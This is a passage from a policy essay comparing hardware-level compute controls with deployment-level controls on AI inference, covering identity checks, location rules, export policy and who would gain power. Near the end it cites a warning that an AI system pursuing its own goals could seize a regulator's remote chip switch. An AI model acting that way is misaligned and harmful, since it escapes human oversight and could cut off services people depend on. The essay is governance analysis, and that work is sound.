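Ansari concludes that much of the world has effective leverage only over inference. That is broadly right, but a country's group can change quickly. Malaysia was in the Compute South in 2023, but its state of Johor is now a major data-centre hub. The count also left out private data centres and Google's TPUs. Even a country with suitable chips can't inspect a model its residents use through a foreign API, so it needs some other influence over the provider, such as a market the provider doesn't want to lose.

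### When can one control replace another?

Ansari tries to work out when a government could apply a control at only one stage, training or inference. Of the 20 inference controls in *Beyond Training*, nine have a close equivalent among hardware controls. For example, a provider can check the identity of people who rent chips or of people who use an API. Another three rely on evidence from the hardware. The remaining eight have either no equivalent or one that works very differently.

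For the nine with a close equivalent, Ansari proposes a "conditional substitution principle". Applying the control only at training gives about the same coverage as applying it only at inference if:

- (a) the regulated activity happens mainly at the stage where the control applies, and
- (b) there is a limit to how far training compute and inference compute can replace each other.

Taken literally, condition (a) can't hold for both options, because an activity can't happen mainly at training and also mainly at inference. The principle makes more sense as a test of a single control, which is enough if most of the activity happens at the stage it covers and people can't easily move that activity to the other stage.

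Condition (b) holds only partly. A developer can move some of the work from training to inference, but not all of it, because the gains from extra inference level off.

#### Identity checks

Checks on people who train models reveal almost nothing about the people who use them. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that renting enough compute for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run would cost at least $100 million, though their assumed chip price and efficiency imply about $520 million. Very few customers can spend that much, so a provider can check them all thoroughly. But someone seeking help with an attack might spend $4.40 on a 10-million-token answer and would never go through that check. Similarly, checking every API user doesn't reveal who is training the next model.

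Condition (a) therefore fails, and a government that cares about both groups needs both checks. The exception is an organisation that trains a model only for its own use, such as a military laboratory, because one check then covers both the developer and the deployer.

#### Location rules

A government might require any model that handles hospital records to run inside the country. Ansari argues that such a rule can't work without hardware that proves where the chips are, but also counts location rules among the controls that major providers already offer. These claims are consistent only if they describe different versions of the rule. A hospital that trusts its provider can rely on a contract that promises local machines, but a regulator that doesn't trust the provider needs evidence from the chip.

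The timing test described earlier can supply part of that evidence by showing that a chip is within a certain distance. But it doesn't show that this chip answered the hospital's request. For that, the chip would also have to sign each answer. So the rule needs these two hardware features only if the regulator distrusts the provider.

Ansari argues that hardware evidence becomes more important as training and inference compute become easier to substitute for each other, because both run on the same chips. This is true for a limit on total computation, which applies however a company divides its chips between training and inference. It is less true for a rule about dangerous answers, because a chip's location doesn't reveal what a user asked.

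### Four cases

The table compares the two approaches in four situations.

| Case | What hardware control reaches | What deployment control reaches | Who must cooperate | Cost to privacy and lawful use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperative company's API | The company's total capacity, but not a single request | Accounts, requests, answers and tools | The company | Filters scan private conversations and block some harmless requests |
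| An open-weight model on rented GPUs | The customer's identity, chip-hours and access to the machine | Customers who obey the law or have something to lose | The cloud provider, and ideally its competitors | Low if the provider uses billing records, high if it inspects files |
| A state's own data centres | Imported chips and equipment; large sites that satellites can see | Almost nothing without the state's consent | Chip-exporting countries, and the state itself for inspections | Export limits also affect universities, hospitals and ordinary companies |
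| A small model on a laptop | Almost nothing | Almost nothing after the download | The developer, before release | Very high, because control would mean monitoring personal computers |

#### A cooperative company's API

Deployment controls are clearly better for stopping a particular dangerous use of a model. A filter can block one answer without affecting service for other users. If a government instead cut an AI company's chip supply by 10%, the company would probably drop its least profitable work, which may not be its most dangerous.

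Hardware control is still useful as a backup, because a company that rents its chips has a reason to keep its promises if the cloud provider can cut it off. Someone outside the company also has to check the filters and logs, because a company can cooperate in public while running them badly.

#### An open-weight model on rented GPUs

Which kind of control works better depends mostly on who rents the machines. Liability and a legal duty to filter answers can work on a company such as Airbnb, but not on someone who opens an account with a stolen identity. In that case only the cloud provider can act, usually after a victim complains.

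Sastry and colleagues describe a way to combine hardware and deployment controls. A developer planning a large deployment on rented chips might have to submit an audit of its model before the provider grants access. The provider would enforce this condition, but a regulator would set it, because providers earn more by approving more customers. The rule would cover a company that wants thousands of GPUs, but a criminal who needs one server would fall below any reasonable size limit. Lowering the limit enough to catch that person would burden many small businesses.

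#### A state's own data centres

Export controls can reduce the number of models a state runs, but they can't restrict what those models do, and a few servers are enough for many intelligence or military tasks. For more precise control, the state has to let inspectors in.

A treaty body would also need different tools from a national regulator. Five of the seven controls that Ansari considers most useful to a national regulator enforce rules directly, for example by filtering answers or suspending a service. Three of the five most useful for an international agreement verify claims: hardware attestation, signed records of tool use and evaluations of a model's capabilities. This makes sense because a treaty body can't easily close an account in another country, but its members can agree on whose evidence they will accept.

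In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari argues that on-chip controls should reliably reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' equipment does, but don't have to be impossible to break. The paper cites an estimate that these controls would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. They would probably affect inference later than frontier training, because older chips without them can still run models.

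Even an agreement that covered every data centre would leave a gap for AI-enabled weapons. Harack and colleagues expect five years of serious effort to allow only limited verification of rules on these weapons, whereas they see good prospects for data centres. A state could therefore take a model that inspectors had checked, compress it and install it in a drone.

#### A small model on a laptop

Ansari suggests that when a model runs outside any platform, even on the deployer's own laptop, governments should fall back on controlling the accelerators it runs on. This doesn't work well for a laptop, which has no data-centre accelerator to control.

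Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving consumer hardware out of compute governance. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Controls on laptops would affect almost everybody, unlike controls on this small group of chips. Any chip feature that could stop a laptop from running a particular model would also let someone decide what other software people may run.

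In this case, neither hardware controls nor deployment controls can do much once the weights are public. Sastry and colleagues suggest using large data centres, which can be governed, to develop defences such as early repairs to software flaws. These would be meant to protect against what people can do with small machines that cannot be governed.

### Who would gain power

Any control strong enough to stop a dangerous user can also stop a political opponent or a competitor. Sastry and colleagues warn that central control over compute could help governments suppress dissent, and that companies might use regulation to protect themselves from competition. They also warn that a hacker, or an AI system pursuing its own goals, could use a regulator's remote switch to disable chips.

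Switching off chips is more dangerous for inference than for training in at least one respect. A laboratory can usually restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy, but if a regulator switched off the chips that a hospital used every day, patients could suffer within minutes. If chips stop working when their licences expire, an error in the licensing system could cause the same harm.

Remote control would also give an exporting country power over its customers. A government in the Compute South might reasonably refuse American chips that the US government could disable. Lehdonvirta and colleagues raise a similar concern about cloud providers, which their home countries could use as geopolitical tools wherever the data centres are.

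Deployment controls give power to companies instead. A few developers already decide who may use the strongest models and for what. Ansari notes that when one company's model runs on another's cloud, the cloud company can add its own monitoring, which customers can't adjust or appeal. Ord adds that inference scaling favours users who can pay for more computation. A rich company could get better answers than a small charity even if both had equal access to the model.

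Open-weight models reduce both kinds of dependence, because no provider can withdraw a downloaded copy. But large-scale users still need chips, and chip ownership has been growing more concentrated even without new controls.

Sastry and colleagues propose five safeguards:

- Exclude small-scale AI computing and chips that aren't for AI.
- Reveal as little as possible. A chip might report only whether a computation followed the rules, for example.
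- Use compute controls only for harms that are too large for anyone to repair or compensate afterwards.
- Review the list of controlled chips and the thresholds at least once a year.
- Limit regulators' powers by law, with judicial review, protection for whistleblowers and public reports.

The first and last safeguards are probably the most important. Privacy technology can hide a user's data from a regulator, but it can't stop the regulator from banning something it shouldn't, whereas an independent court can. The first safeguard protects most people, but it deliberately leaves some dangerous uses out of reach, and will leave more as small models improve. That seems acceptable as long as other defences can deal with those uses.

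Another proposal is to divide control of a chip among several parties. A very large job would start only after, say, a regulator, an auditor and an international body had all signed it, much as several people are needed to unlock nuclear weapons. Shared control prevents one party from starting a dangerous job alone, but it also lets each party block useful work. It might suit a few exceptional training runs, but it would be a poor fit for inference, where a service has to answer millions of requests a day, unless the parties approved whole deployments in advance.

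### Where governments have to choose

One rule can use both hardware and deployment controls, so some arguments over which is better disappear in practice. Under the January 2026 policy on H200 exports, for example, the government uses its power over chip sales to make buyers control who rents the chips, including for inference. Conversely, an auditor of a deployed model can use attestation to confirm, from a chip's signature, which weights the chip loaded.

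A harder choice to avoid is whether to deny a foreign company chips or rent them to it. Denial limits how much the company can run. Renting gives it more capacity but lets the provider see how many chips it uses and cut it off later. A government that wants a rival to have less AI should prefer denial, while one that mainly wants to watch for particular abuses should prefer renting. A government can't fully have both, because the provider can't monitor a company that has no access. Sastry and colleagues warn that denial encourages a separate supply chain, which would eventually weaken controls on hardware.

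The November 2026 rule on remote access relies mostly on denying access to large Chinese users, with an allowance of about 750 H100s. This is reasonable if the aim is to limit China's total capacity, but it is a poor way to find a dangerous user, who can stay far below the allowance.

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can filter requests and correct mistakes, but its customers depend on its decisions. If it publishes the weights, people gain independence and the developer permanently loses those controls. Hardware limits can reduce how many copies a large organisation runs, but they can't restore the ability to refuse one person's request. Keeping the weights private is therefore worth some concentration of power when a single copy of the model could help someone cause a catastrophe. It isn't worth it for most weaker models, because the possible harm is smaller and the benefits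 of independent use are much the same.
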